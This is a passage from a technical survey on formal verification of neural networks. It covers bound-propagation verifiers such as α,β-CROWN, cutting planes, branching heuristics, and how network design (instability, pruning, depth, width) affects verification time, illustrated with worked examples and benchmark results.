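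CROWN sets the slopes with a quick rule of thumb. *Fast and Complete* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) treats them as parameters to optimise, a method now known as α-CROWN. The bound is a differentiable function of the slopes, so the software that trains neural networks can compute which way to move each slope to tighten it. Any slope between 0 and 1 gives a valid bound, so the verifier can stop after any number of steps.

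α-CROWN can produce tighter bounds than an exact linear program over the triangles, because the slopes in early layers also affect l and u in later layers. It can therefore tighten the relaxation itself while it optimises the output bound. A linear program cannot do this, because the problem stops being linear once l and u become variables. If the intermediate bounds are held fixed, α-CROWN can at best match the linear program. In an example that Xu and colleagues plotted, the linear program was much tighter than CROWN with its default slopes, but α-CROWN soon produced a tighter bound still. A new linear program built from the improved intermediate bounds was slightly tighter again.

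### Splitting, and what to do with the constraint

The property to prove in the example is y ≤ 2.5, and the first bound of 3 is too loose. Splitting h1 and then h2 gives the following:

| Subproblem | Linear upper bound on y | Largest value over the box |
|---|---|---|
| No split | x1 + 2 | 3 |
| h1 inactive | (x1 − x2)/2 + 1 | 2 |
| h1 active | 1.5·x1 + 0.5·x2 + 1 | 3 |
| h1 active, h2 active | 2·x1 | 2 |
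| h1 active, h2 inactive | x1 + x2 | 2 |

The verifier closes the inactive half without splitting h2. The active half still has a bound of 3, so the verifier splits h2 there, and both parts then have a bound of 2. The proof has three leaves, compared with four cases in the proof by hand. This difference is trivial, but in a large network, closing a branch near the top of the tree avoids far more cases.

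In this calculation the split changes the formula for h1, but the verifier does not use the constraint that comes with the split, which is x1 + x2 ≥ 0 in the active half. This omission can prevent a proof. Let x1 range from 0.1 to 1 and x2 from −1 to 1, and suppose that a verifier tries to prove y ≥ 0.1 with both slopes at 0. It gets only y ≥ 0, so it eventually splits both neurons. When both are inactive, y = 0 and the property seems to fail. No input belongs to this case, because x1 + x2 < 0 and x1 − x2 < 0 together imply x1 < 0. But the verifier cannot detect the contradiction and has no neurons left to split. Xu and colleagues proved that branch and bound with this kind of bounding is incomplete for this reason, and they used a linear programming solver as a fallback to detect such empty cases.

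*Beta-CROWN* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) removed the need for it. Its method, β-CROWN, adds each split constraint to the bound with a Lagrange multiplier β ≥ 0, a standard tool from optimisation. In the impossible case, z1 and z2 are both at most 0, so β(z1 + z2) is also at most 0, which makes it a valid lower bound on y. It equals 2β·x1, which is at least 0.2β. This lower bound grows without limit as β grows, which can only happen if no input falls in this case.

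Multipliers also tighten the bounds of cases that do contain inputs. Suppose the output is h2 − h1 on the original box, with h1 active. Back-substitution gives the upper bound −x1/2 − 3·x2/2 + 1, whose maximum over the box is 3, at x1 = x2 = −1. At that point x1 + x2 = −2, so h1 would be inactive and the point lies outside the branch. Inside the branch x1 + x2 is never negative, so adding a positive multiple β of it keeps the bound valid there and lowers the bound at points outside. With β = 1 the bound becomes x1/2 − x2/2 + 1, whose maximum over the box is 2, the true maximum in the branch.

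β-CROWN chooses β by gradient steps together with the slopes, and as with the slopes, any permitted value is safe. Wang and colleagues proved that with optimal α and β and fixed intermediate bounds, it gives the same answer as the linear program with the split constraints included. It also recognises empty cases, so branch and bound becomes complete again without an outside solver. The verifier built on these two methods has the name α,β-CROWN.

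### Why cheap bounds beat exact ones

Back-substitution consists mostly of matrix multiplications, much like running or training the network. Graphics processors (GPUs) do these fast and can process a whole batch of subproblems at once. The simplex method moves from one solution to the next in small steps that each depend on the one before, so a GPU helps little. A linear programming solver therefore typically works through the subproblems one by one, or a few at a time on separate processor cores.

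Xu and colleagues compared their bound propagation verifier with one based on linear programs. They tested both on three networks that classify small colour photographs, with one processor, one GPU and an hour per property. On the deepest network, the verifier based on linear programs took 2,855 seconds on average and ran out of time on 54% of the properties. The bound propagation verifier took 82 seconds on average and ran out of time on 1.6%, although it needed about four times as many branches. Both verifiers chose their splits by the same basic rule, so the difference in speed came from how they computed bounds.

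β-CROWN pushed the trade further. On the network called Base, the linear programming verifier averaged 2,368 seconds and about 1,000 branches per property, while β-CROWN with the same splitting rule averaged 226 seconds and about 510,000 branches. That is more than two seconds per branch against less than half a millisecond. Wang and colleagues took the older verifier's times from its developers, so some of the difference may be due to the machines. A factor of 5,000 per branch leaves plenty of room for that. The multipliers paid off too: on the deepest network, β-CROWN needed about 200 branches where α-CROWN, which ignores split constraints, had needed about 2,500.

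Solving an exact linear program at every node reduces the number of nodes, but not by nearly enough to make up for the extra solving time. Semidefinite programming had the same problem. It can give tighter bounds than linear programming, but it takes much more computation. One semidefinite verifier took more than 20 hours per image and reached a certified accuracy (the share of test images that the network classifies correctly and the verifier proves locally robust) of 43.4% on a digit classifier. β-CROWN reached 70.5% at 21 seconds per image. Its bounds started out looser, but it computed them quickly enough to tighten them by splitting.

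### The limit on relaxing one neuron at a time

Optimisation cannot reduce the first bound in the example to less than 3. At x1 = 1 and x2 = 0, both neurons have the input 1, and each triangle allows an output of 1.5. An exact linear program over the two triangles therefore also returns 3, although the true maximum is 2.

*A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* (Salman, Yang and colleagues, 2019) showed that this limit applies to a whole family of methods. Many verifiers of the time relaxed each neuron separately and differed only in the relaxation they used and how they solved the resulting problem. Some worked on the linear program itself and others on its dual, an equivalent problem whose variables are multipliers. None of them can give a tighter bound than the one obtained from the tightest possible relaxation of each neuron taken alone. For ReLUs,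 that relaxation is the triangle.

To test whether existing methods were close enough to the barrier for it to matter, Salman and colleagues used more than 22 CPU-years to solve the optimal relaxation exactly for digit and photograph classifiers. The largest radius at which they could prove robustness was only slightly larger than with a faster, looser method. A standard attack (a gradient search for counterexamples) first succeeded at radii 1.5 to 5 times as large. The true limit lies between the two, so weak attacks could explain part of the gap. But where mixed-integer programming gave exact answers, the relaxation still proved robustness for a much smaller share of images than were actually robust, which suggests that the relaxation also contributes to the gap.

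α-CROWN's advantage over linear programs doesn't contradict this. It beats programs built on loose intermediate bounds, whereas the barrier assumes that every intermediate bound is as tight as the relaxation allows. Splitting does get past the barrier, since a split neuron needs no relaxation. The other ways past it use constraints that the triangles leave out.

One of them, *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* (2020), still handles neurons one at a time, but relaxes each as a function of its separate inputs rather than of their weighted sum z. In the example, h1 = ReLU(x1 + x2) cannot exceed 1 + x2, because x1 is at most 1 and x2 is at least −1. Likewise, h2 cannot exceed 1 − x2. Adding the two bounds gives y ≤ 2, the exact answer, without a split. The triangle's upper line for h1 is 1 + (x1 + x2)/2, which is looser at the points that determine the bound on y.

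Multi-neuron relaxations bound several neurons jointly. In the example, h1 + h2 ≤ x1 + 1 holds everywhere in the box, and again gives y ≤ 2. But the number of possible groups of neurons grows very quickly, and good joint constraints take time to compute. Shmuel and Katz (2026), in *Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation*, compute them only for a few neurons. They choose these with the rules normally used to decide which neuron to split, reasoning that such rules already pick out neurons whose relaxation is too loose. They added this to Marabou and tested it on local robustness queries for fully connected digit classifiers. Marabou then solved 49% more queries in 17% less time. This is a large improvement for one verifier on one type of small network, but it doesn't show whether the joint constraints would be worth computing in a GPU verifier that can split thousands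 of times per second.

### Cutting planes

General mixed-integer solvers have long used cutting planes, or cuts, to tighten loose relaxations. A cut is an extra linear constraint that every true solution satisfies but that excludes some of the false solutions the relaxation allows. In the encoding of Tjeng and colleagues, for instance, the relaxation allows a neuron's variable a (1 for active, 0 for inactive) to take fractions such as 0.5, and cuts remove many of these.

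Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *General Cutting Planes for Bound-Propagation-Based Neural Network Verification*, started from the observation that the best specialised verifiers ran out of time on certain problems that an ordinary mixed-integer solver finished fairly quickly, sometimes without any branching. They attributed the solver's success to its cuts, which are constraints that can link neurons in different layers. CROWN and β-CROWN could not use such constraints.

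GCP-CROWN extends back-substitution to constraints on any set of neurons, including the variables a, again using multipliers. A mixed-integer solver with its branching switched off produces the cuts on the CPU, while the GPU branches and uses the cuts as they arrive. A solver that is too slow to verify a large network can still find good cuts for it quickly. GCP-CROWN was the first verifier to solve every problem in the oval20 benchmark, taking under five seconds on average. On the harder oval21 benchmark, it verified twice as many instances as the best entrant in the 2021 verification competition.

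BICCOS, a successor from 2024, takes its cuts from the branch-and-bound search instead. Suppose the verifier has ruled out counterexamples in the branch where h1 is active and h2 is inactive. Any remaining counterexample cannot have a1 = 1 and a2 = 0, so the verifier may add the constraint a1 ≤ a2. An SMT solver would express the same information as the learned clause "h1 is inactive or h2 is active". The inequality also limits the fractional values of a1 and a2, so it can tighten the bound in branches where neither neuron has been split yet.

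### Updating the inner bounds during the search

In theory, β-CROWN can re-optimise every intermediate bound after every split, but in practice this takes too much computation because a network has far more hidden neurons than outputs. Zhou, Chavez and colleagues (2025) point out in *Clip-and-Verify* that existing implementations therefore computed the intermediate bounds once, at the start, and afterwards optimised only the bound on the output. Even deep in the search tree, the verifier still used values of l and u computed for the whole input set.

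Their remedy is to shrink the input set. The first bound in the example, y ≤ x1 + 2, proves y ≤ 2.5 only where x1 ≤ 0.5, so the verifier still has to check inputs with x1 between 0.5 and 1. On this smaller box, the lower bound of both z1 and z2 rises from −2 to −0.5 while the upper bound stays at 2, and the upper line of each neuron drops to 0.8z + 0.4. The sum is now y ≤ 1.6·x1 + 0.8, which is at most 2.4. This proves the property without splitting any neurons.

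Split constraints can shrink the box in the same way. Zhou and colleagues call this relaxed clipping. It is very fast because the verifier keeps the linear bounds of the hidden neurons from the start and only has to re-evaluate them over the smaller box. For a network with about 6,000 hidden neurons, this took 0.3 seconds per subproblem, compared with 10 seconds for propagating everything again. A more thorough version, complete clipping, uses the constraints directly to recompute the bounds of selected neurons. With one constraint, the verifier has to choose a single multiplier, which it can do exactly by sorting. With several, it adjusts one multiplier at a time. When Zhou and colleagues tried the linear programming solver Gurobi instead, limited to ten steps per problem, a round took 2.47 seconds rather than 0.0028 for similar accuracy.

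The number of subproblems fell sharply, but the running time often fell by less:

- **ACAS Xu:** complete clipping cut the subproblems from 7.2 million to 1.5 million and the time from 281 to 169 seconds. Relaxed clipping left more subproblems, but could finish in 150 seconds.
- **Stability of neural controllers:** complete clipping removed 96% of the subproblems, which is the headline figure, and 27% of the time.
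- **Networks used inside computer systems:** complete clipping halved the number of subproblems and nearly doubled the time, from 1,581 to 2,846 seconds. Relaxed clipping brought it down to about 1,200.

The clearest gain came on two tasks about the stability of a simulated quadrotor (a drone with four rotors), where α,β-CROWN ran out of time after three days. With complete clipping, the first took 22 hours and more than a billion subproblems, and the second took 29 hours. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, list Clip-and-Verify as that year's addition to α,β-CROWN.

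Zhou and colleagues' experiments also show how much each step since β-CROWN has contributed to certified accuracy. The last column gives the share of images that the network classifies correctly and for which no attack has succeeded, so certified accuracy cannot exceed it.

| Network | β-CROWN | GCP-CROWN | BICCOS | BICCOS with clipping | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, CNN-A-Adv | 71.0% | 71.5% | 76.0% | 76.0% | 76.5% |
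| Photographs, CNN-A-Mix | 42.0% | 47.5% | 48.0% | 48.0% | 53.0% |
| Photographs, CNN-B-Adv | 47.0% | 49.5% | 51.0% | 51.5% | 65.0% |
| Photographs, CIFAR-100 | 59.5% | – | 60.5% | 65.5% | 84.0% |
| Photographs, TinyImageNet | 67.5% | – | 69.0% | 72.0% | 78.5% |

The verifier has almost nothing left to prove on the digit classifier. Clipping helped more than the cuts on the two largest networks, but four years of work on the solver raised verified accuracy there by only about five percentage points. On CIFAR-100, verified accuracy is still more than 18 points below the upper bound found by attacks.

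### Choosing what to split

The order of the splits can greatly change the size of the search tree. *Learning to Split* (Swisa and Katz, 2025) gives a small example in which splitting one neuron also settles another. The inputs are x1, between −1 and 1, and x2, between 0 and 1, and the two neurons receive 2·x1 and x1 − x2. If the verifier splits the first neuron, x1 ≤ 0 in the inactive case. Since x2 is never negative, x1 − x2 ≤ 0 as well, so the second neuron must also be inactive and the branch needs no more splits.

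A widely used rule, BaBSR, scores each unstable neuron by estimating from its current bounds how much a split would improve the output bound. Filtered smart branching (FSB) takes the neurons with the best scores, computes the bounds that would follow from splitting each of them, and picks the neuron whose split gives the best bounds. Despite the extra computation, replacing BaBSR with FSB cut β-CROWN's average time on the Base network from 226 to 118 seconds in tests by Wang and colleagues.

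Davis, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Lookahead Branching for Neural Network Verification*, look two splits ahead instead of one. This takes a lot of computation, so they do it only near the top of the tree, where a bad choice does the most damage, and then return to the usual rule. They tested it in two very different verifiers, Marabou and α,β-CROWN. In Marabou, on a benchmark with unusually broad input regions, the number of solved instances rose from 30 to 47 out of 235, which the paper reports as a 57% increase. The gain depends on the settings, and most of the other lookahead depths they tried solved 36. On digit classifiers the changes were small, and in two cases lookahead solved slightly fewer instances. In α,β-CROWN, which already used FSB, lookahead made the search 15% to 24% faster on average and solved two more instances across six networks.

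If lookahead shows that another neuron is active in both halves of a trial split, that neuron must be active in the whole subproblem, and the verifier never has to split it. Davis and colleagues used lemmas of this kind only in Marabou, because tightening one neuron's bounds can loosen others under CROWN's adaptive choice of slopes. In *Learning Lookahead Lemmas for Neural Network Verification*, Davis and Wu (2026) later derived lemmas about neuron phases in both verifiers and proved up to 34% more instances.

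Swisa and Katz replace the fixed rule with a learned one. Their agent chooses each split based on the current bounds of each neuron, the scores from existing rules and the state of the search. It first learns to imitate the existing rules and then improves by reinforcement learning, with a penalty for the size of the subtree that each choice produces. About two hours of training on roughly 5% of the queries cut Marabou's average time on the rest by between 6% and 56%, depending on the type of query and the rule it replaced. They trained a separate agent for each of two sets of queries, both about the ACAS Xu networks. The approach suits verifying many properties of the same network, but these results don't show that an agent trained on one network would help on another.

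### Is this the theory solver of 2018?

Kuper and colleagues called for a solver with a built-in notion of the ReLU, and α,β-CROWN is one in a sense. Its parts correspond to those of an SMT solver. Branching corresponds to the SAT search and bounding to the theory solver, an unbounded multiplier signals a contradiction, and BICCOS's cuts are learned clauses in another notation. NeuralSAT makes the correspondence explicit by using bounds of this kind inside a DPLL(T) search.

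But the ReLU matters less here than it did in Reluplex. Back-substitution needs only a line above and a line below each activation function, and Ladner and colleagues list tanh, trigonometric functions and max-pooling among the operations that α,β-CROWN supports. α,β-CROWN is fast because it exploits what networks have in common: they consist of layers, most of their computation is matrix multiplication, and the software that trains them can also optimise bounds on them. Hardware also helped, as Kuper had speculated, though it was ordinary GPUs rather than chips for low-precision networks.

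Some bound-propagation verifiers still use general-purpose solvers. GCP-CROWN relies on one for its cuts, and α,β-CROWN passes some smaller networks to a mixed-integer solver, along with tight bounds from α-CROWN. The whole system could fairly be called a domain-specific solver, but calling it a theory solver would be a stretch. Researchers seem to have stopped treating the two traditions as rivals. Katz and Barrett, who helped create Reluplex, co-authored the lookahead paper with two developers of α,β-CROWN.

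## What it means for a network to be amenable to verification

The solvers described so far take the network as given. The second route changes the network, and Kuper and colleagues wanted the result to be "more amenable to SMT-based verification". They had to specify the kind of verifier because amenability doesn't depend on the network alone. A network is amenable to verification, for a given property and verifier, if the verifier settles the property with little computation. The property includes the input set, so a network can be amenable at one radius and not at a slightly larger one.

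### One change, different effects

Suppose one adds 2 to the input of each hidden neuron in the example network:

- h1 = ReLU(x1 + x2 + 2)
- h2 = ReLU(x1 − x2 + 2)
- y = h1 + h2

With x1 and x2 still between −1 and 1, the inputs of both neurons now lie in [0, 4]. Both neurons are therefore stable, so y = 2·x1 + 4 everywhere in the box and the true maximum is 6. Linear bound propagation computes this maximum exactly. Interval arithmetic gives each neuron the range [0, 4] and so an upper bound of 8 on y, which is 2 too high, the same error as for the original network.

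Some verifiers instead use a Lipschitz constant, which bounds how far the output can move per unit of change in the input. They evaluate the network at the centre of the box and add the constant times the radius. The exact constant is 2 for both networks, if we measure a change by the largest change to any single input. It is hard to compute for a large network, so a verifier may multiply together one constant per layer, which here gives 2 × 2 = 4.

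| Method, without splitting | Original network (true maximum 2) | Shifted network (true maximum 6) |
|---|---|---|
| Interval arithmetic | 4 | 8 |
| Linear bounds (CROWN) | 3 | 6 |
| Lipschitz constant, layer by layer | 4 | 8 |
| Exact Lipschitz constant | 2 | 6 |

The shift made the network amenable to CROWN and changed nothing for the other three methods. Interval arithmetic can still prove y ≤ 6.5 if the verifier cuts the box into four slices along x2, because the upper bound it computes on each slice is 6 plus the slice's width. Slicing is practical here only because the network has just two inputs.

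Stability limits what a network can compute. The shifted network is linear on the box, so it cannot output 0 over a whole region and rise outside it, as the original could. This limit may matter little for local robustness, since a network can be linear in a tiny box around each image and still be nonlinear between the boxes. It matters more for the broad input sets of the ACAS Xu properties, where a network with only stable neurons would have to give linear scores.

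### What the usual proxies predict

The only sure way to find out how long a verifier will take is to run it, so researchers look for faster measurements that predict the running time. In *Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances*, Troxell, Alexandr and colleagues (2026) rejected more than twenty candidates and kept five. One is the smallest margin by which the correct class wins among sampled inputs. Another is the number of different gradients in the sample, which roughly measures how many linear pieces the network has in the sampled region. The table below shows the other three, along with two popular proxies that the researchers rejected, parameter count and the Lipschitz constant. The properties are y ≤ 2.5 for the original example network and y ≤ 6.5 for the shifted one, so both hold with a margin of 0.5.

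| Proxy | Original | Shifted | Most informative about |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameter count | same | same | time and memory for one round of bounds |
| Unstable neurons | 2 of 2 | 0 of 2 | verifiers that split neurons |
| Relative gap, interval bounds | 4 | 4 | interval arithmetic |
| Relative gap, linear bounds | 2 | 0 | CROWN, and branch and bound built on it |
| Exact Lipschitz constant | 2 | 2 | verifiers that use the constant directly |
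| Effective input dimension | 1.25 | 1 | verifiers that split the input box |

The relative gap is the distance between the true margin and the margin a relaxation can prove, divided by the true margin. Troxell and colleagues measure it with interval bounds because they are quick to compute for any architecture. In the example, both networks have the same interval gap, but CROWN proves one network's property immediately and has to split for the other's. A gap measured with one relaxation is therefore not a reliable guide to how well another will perform.

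Parameter count is an unreliable guide to how hard a network is to verify, since large networks can be easy and small ones hard. For one set of tests, Troxell and colleagues built networks whose first part maps the whole input box to a single point, so the layers that follow, up to 50 wide ones, are constant on the box. The four verifiers that could read these networks verified all five in about 4 to 6 seconds on average. In another set, the networks had only two hidden layers of 5 to 100 neurons, but the perturbation radius was up to 99.99% of the exact radius at which robustness fails. α,β-CROWN could not settle 12 of these 31 problems in ten minutes.

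The number of unstable neurons is more useful, but it depends on the method used to compute the bounds. Zhong, Wang and Khoo (2023) note in *Expediting Neural Network Verification via Network Reduction* that deciding whether a neuron is stable is itself NP-hard. In practice, "unstable" means that a quick method failed to determine the neuron's sign. Troxell and colleagues also found that the unstable share had little effect on timeouts when the effective input dimension was small.

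This dimension measures how many input values the margin depends on. For a gradient g, it is (|g₁| + … + |gₙ|)² / (g₁² + … + gₙ²), averaged over sampled inputs. It equals r if the margin depends equally on r input values and on no others. On seven photograph problems that at most two of the five verifiers could prove, the dimension was above 1,000, more than twice the highest value for any digit problem. Some of that difference comes from image size, since the photographs have 3,072 input values and the digits have 784.

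Which problems are easier to verify can depend on the verifier. In one family of tests, the neurons come in pairs. Each neuron is unstable by itself, but at least one in each pair is active for every input. PyRAT, a verifier from the French institute CEA-List, proved all 14 cases, while α,β-CROWN proved 13, NeuralSAT 6 and Marabou 2. On the small networks with radii near the limit, NeuralSAT proved 27 of 31 and the other three proved 19 each. All the verifiers ran without a GPU, which probably held back α,β-CROWN, so these results are a poor guide to which verifier is best overall.

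Verification difficulty can also depend more on the property being verified than on the network. Troxell and colleagues tested α,β-CROWN on classifiers with polynomial activation functions. The verifier proved all five problems at every hidden-layer width they tried from 50 to 500 neurons, taking 6 to 8 seconds on average. But it proved only one of five within five minutes when they moved the edge of the input box from 0.005 to 0.0001 away from a known point on the decision boundary.

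### The same function, written differently

Two networks can compute the same function and still differ in how hard they are to verify. For example, the function that equals 0 for negative x, x between 0 and 1, and 1 for x above 1 can be written as ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 1) or as 1 − ReLU(1 − ReLU(x)). Both versions use two ReLUs. For x between 0 and 2, interval arithmetic gives the range [−1, 2] for the first version and the exact range, [0, 1], for the second.

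Baader, Müller and colleagues gave the second version in *Expressivity of ReLU-Networks under Convex Relaxations* (2023). They proved that any monotone (never changing direction) piecewise linear function of one input can be computed by a ReLU network for which interval arithmetic gives exact bounds on every input interval. With two inputs, however, no finite ReLU network that computes max(x1, x2) gets exact bounds on every input box from the triangle relaxation, or from any other relaxation that treats neurons one at a time.

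Rewriting a network can also make it harder to verify. For any numbers z and c, z = c + ReLU(z − c) − ReLU(c − z). If z is the input of a stable active neuron and c lies strictly inside z's range, this formula replaces the stable neuron with two unstable ones that compute the same value. In the shifted example network, setting c = 2 turns h1 into 2 + ReLU(x1 + x2) − ReLU(−x1 − x2), and h2 changes in the same way. The network now has four unstable neurons. Without splitting, CROWN's best upper bound rises from 6 to 7, which is too loose to prove y ≤ 6.5. The interval bound remains 8.

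*Destabilizing Neurons to Generate Challenging Neural Network Verification Benchmarks* (Li and Nguyen, 2025) presents ReluSplitter, a tool based on this identity. It computes bounds for one layer, picks stable active neurons, replaces each with such a pair and adds a layer that recombines the outputs. In convolutional layers it splits whole filters, choosing c to destabilise as many positions as possible. The correct answer to the verification problem stays the same, so the tool is useful for testing verifiers. Kaulen and colleagues list ReluSplitter problems among the 2025 competition benchmarks, and Ladner and colleagues do the same for 2026.

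The rewritten network is also larger, so Li and Nguyen made a control version with the same added neurons but with constants that create no extra instability. They started from problems that the verifiers could solve in one or two minutes and gave the altered versions three times as long. The table shows the slowdown of the rewritten network minus that of the control. A value of 1 means that the extra instability added as much time as the original problem took.

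| Benchmark | Verifier | Mean | Median | Largest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu (156 problems) | α,β-CROWN | 0.06 | 0.02 | 0.51 |
| | Marabou | 1.59 | 0.32 | 55.40 |
| | NeuralSAT | 0.72 | 0.09 | 5.62 |
| | nnenum | 0.31 | 0.04 | 3.74 |
| Digits, fully connected (41) | α,β-CROWN | 11.54 | 0.02 | 148.69 |
| | Marabou | 5.82 | 0.73 | 19.26 |
| | NeuralSAT | 5.28 | 0.25 | 65.04 |
| | nnenum | 5.91 | 3.01 | 52.93 |
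| Photographs, convolutional (86) | α,β-CROWN | 1.86 | 0.79 | 24.87 |
| | NeuralSAT | 8.72 | 1.49 | 44.45 |
| Photographs, residual (67) | α,β-CROWN | 3.17 | 0.00 | 185.25 |
| | NeuralSAT | 3.87 | 0.68 | 78.37 |

This is close to the experiment needed to test the first premise of 2018, since it compares networks of equal size that differ in their number of unstable neurons. The control changed the mean time by between −23% and +58% in eleven of the twelve rows, so size explains little of the slowdown. The exception is α,β-CROWN on the residual networks, where the control took about four times as long as the original. The result supports the premise that much of the verification time is due to unstable neurons.

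The effect is very uneven, though. Most medians are below 1, and Li and Nguyen attribute this to easy problems where starting the program takes most of the time. The means are probably too low, because the time limit cuts off the worst cases. Of 55 rewritten photograph problems on which α,β-CROWN or NeuralSAT had run out of time, only 7 became solvable with a limit of 20 minutes. The near-zero effect on α,β-CROWN for ACAS Xu may come from splitting the input box, which depends less on the state of individual neurons.

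Extra neurons can also help. Mao, Zhang and Vechev (2024) proved in *Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification* that adding a polynomial number of well-chosen ReLUs to a network, without changing its function, can allow a relaxation that treats all the neurons in a layer jointly to give exact bounds. Without them, its bounds can be off by an arbitrarily large amount. The theorem does not cover speed, but it shows that amenability cannot be defined in general as having fewer ReLUs.

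### Simplifying a network before verification

REDNet, a tool by Zhong and colleagues, rewrites networks in the opposite direction. It uses CROWN to find neurons that are stable on the input set, then deletes those that are always inactive and merges the always-active ones in each layer into as many new neurons as the next layer has. Where necessary, it raises the new neurons' biases to keep them active and subtracts the same amount afterwards. It starts with the last hidden layer because the output layer is small.

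In the shifted example network, REDNet would merge h1 and h2 into one neuron with the input 2·x1 + 4. The x2 terms cancel, so interval arithmetic on the reduced network gives 6, the exact maximum. The network was amenable only to linear bounds before the merger, and is now amenable to intervals as well. REDNet could not undo ReluSplitter's changes this way, because the neurons ReluSplitter adds are unstable.

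Across twelve image classifiers, Zhong and colleagues reduced the number of ReLUs by a factor of 10.6 on average. α,β-CROWN then ran only 1.52 times as fast and proved 11 more properties. Even on the largest network, where an average of 7,207 of 286,820 ReLUs remained, it ran only 2.5 times as fast. Such small speedups would be expected if most of the running time goes to the unstable neurons, all of which remain. The older verifier PRIMA, which refines its bounds by solving linear and mixed-integer programs on the CPU, gained more, running about twice as fast and verifying 61% more images.

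REDNet's reduced network matches the original exactly on the input set but may behave differently elsewhere. A second kind of reduction is inexact even on the input set. In *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks*, Elboher, Isac and colleagues (2025) describe a method that removes neurons with similar bounds and replaces their contribution with an interval. In the original example network, one could replace h2 with its range [0, 2], which leaves y between h1 and h1 + 2. If the smaller network satisfies a property, so does the original, because the original's outputs all lie within these ranges. However, a counterexample from the smaller network may be spurious. At x1 = 0 and x2 = 1, the smaller network allows y = 3, which violates y ≤ 2.5, but the true output is 1. The verifier then has to restore some neurons and try again. Elboher and colleagues propose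 a formal proof in two parts, one about the smaller network and one showing that its output ranges contain the original's outputs, but they have not yet reported experiments.

Although both methods change the network, they belong to the solver route. The developer trains and deploys the original network, and the smaller one exists only inside the verifier, for a single query. The network REDNet produces would not be safe to deploy, since it matches the original only on one input set. Pruning a trained network and deploying the result belongs to the design route, because the proof is about the pruned network and any loss of accuracy affects users. A rewriting that preserves the function on all inputs could serve either route, because a developer could deploy the rewritten network or a verifier could do the rewriting.

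## Size, shape, activation and number precision: the 2018 proposals tested

Kuper and colleagues made five suggestions to network designers: keep the network small and prune it, prefer many narrow layers to a few wide ones, replace one large network with a family of small ones, use piecewise-linear activation functions, and store numbers at low precision. Unlike the rewritings in the previous section, all of these can change what the network computes, so accuracy matters as well as verification time.

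### Smaller and pruned networks

Kuper and colleagues thought it unsurprising that smaller networks are generally easier to verify. A case study on motorway driving supports this, but only roughly. In *Neural Networks for Safety-Critical Applications* (2017), Cheng, Diehl and colleagues trained several networks to predict a car's motion from 84 inputs. They then used mixed-integer programming to find the highest sideways speed each network could output when another vehicle was on the left. This took 5 seconds for the smallest network, 4×10, and 3.7 hours for the 4×50 network. The solver ran out of time on the 4×60 network, although it could prove in three hours that the speed never exceeds 3 metres per second. But the 4×20 network took 549 seconds, while the larger 4×25 network took only 28. All the networks were trained on the same data, so chance differences in training can affect verification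 time more than a moderate difference in size.

Pruning sets some of a trained network's weights to zero. One way it can help a verifier is by making neurons stable. With x1 and x2 between −1 and 1, the input of ReLU(x1 + 0.1·x2 + 1) ranges from −0.1 to 2.1, so the neuron is unstable. Pruning the 0.1 weight leaves x1 + 1, which is never negative, so the neuron becomes stable. Pruning can also make a stable neuron unstable. If a neuron receives x1 + 0.5·h, and h lies between 2 and 4, its input is never negative. Pruning the 0.5 weight leaves x1, which can be negative or positive.

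The clearest measurements come from networks whose weights are −1, 0 or 1 and whose neurons output 0 or 1. In *Efficient Exact Verification of Binarized Neural Networks*, Jia and Rinard (2020) compared two methods of choosing which weights to set to zero during training. The older method, ternary quantisation, zeroes every weight below a threshold. Their method, BinMask, learns an on/off switch for each weight.

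| | Digits, ternary | Digits, BinMask | Photographs, ternary | Photographs, BinMask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero weights, whole network | 81% | 84% | 82% | 79% |
| Zero weights, two convolutional layers | 16%, 40% | 91%, 90% | 16%, 48% | 84%, 85% |
| Mean solving time | 756 s | 0.002 s | 0.267 s | 0.003 s |
| Test accuracy | 97.6% | 97.4% | 54.8% | 55.2% |

On photographs, the BinMask network had fewer zeros overall, but the solver ran about 90 times as fast on it. A convolutional layer applies the same weights at many positions in the image, so each non-zero weight in the layer adds many terms to the problem. The test used only 40 images per network, and the networks had no robustness training, but differences this large are unlikely to be due to chance.

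The evidence is less direct for ordinary ReLU networks. REDNet's modest speedups suggest that removing stable neurons helps α,β-CROWN only a little, so pruning should help mainly where it removes unstable neurons or makes them stable. Experiments at MIT in 2018 combined pruning with ℓ1 regularisation (a penalty on large weights) and other changes to training. Pruning probably helps verification, but the share of weights removed is a poor measure of how much it helps.

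### Many narrow layers or a few wide ones

Kuper and colleagues observed that their solver generally handled many layers of a few neurons each better than a few layers of many neurons. They offered no explanation, and counting the possible combinations of active and inactive ReLUs suggests that the deeper networks should be harder, at least when there are few inputs. Each ReLU in the first layer switches along a flat boundary in the input space. With five inputs, as in ACAS Xu, 300 such boundaries create at most about 20 billion regions, so a single layer of 300 ReLUs can produce only a tiny fraction of the 2^300 combinations. In a deeper network, later layers can divide each of these regions again, which allows far more combinations.

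Bounds also loosen with depth. Suppose each layer maps (a, b) to (a + b, a − b), with biases large enough to keep every ReLU active. Apart from constants, two layers turn (a, b) into (2a, 2b), so the true range of each value doubles every two layers, while the range computed by interval arithmetic doubles at every layer. After ten layers, the true range is 32 times as wide as at the start and the computed range is 1,024 times as wide.

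Greater width also loosens intervals, but more slowly than greater depth. In an untrained network with d layers, n inputs, n neurons per layer, no activation functions, and weights of size 1/√n with random signs, each layer widens the intervals by a factor of √n. The true ranges hardly grow after the first layer, so the final intervals are too wide by a factor of roughly n^((d−1)/2). That factor is about 12 for 300 neurons in two layers of 150, but about 18,000 for the same number in six layers of 50. Training on interval bounds has to counteract this growth, which is greater in deeper networks.

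CROWN's linear bounds would be exact in both examples because there is nothing to relax. With unstable ReLUs, however, the error in one layer widens the bounds on the next, which can make more of that layer's neurons unstable. *Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-Bound for General Nonlinearities* (Shi, Jin and colleagues, 2024) tested digit classifiers with layers of 100 neurons and smooth activation functions. At the same radius, its verifier proved robustness for 71 of 100 images on a six-layer sigmoid network and 62 on a nine-layer one, although attacks failed on almost the same number of images (93 and 92). For tanh networks, it verified 65 and 59. The deeper networks also had 50% more neurons, so depth may not be the only cause.

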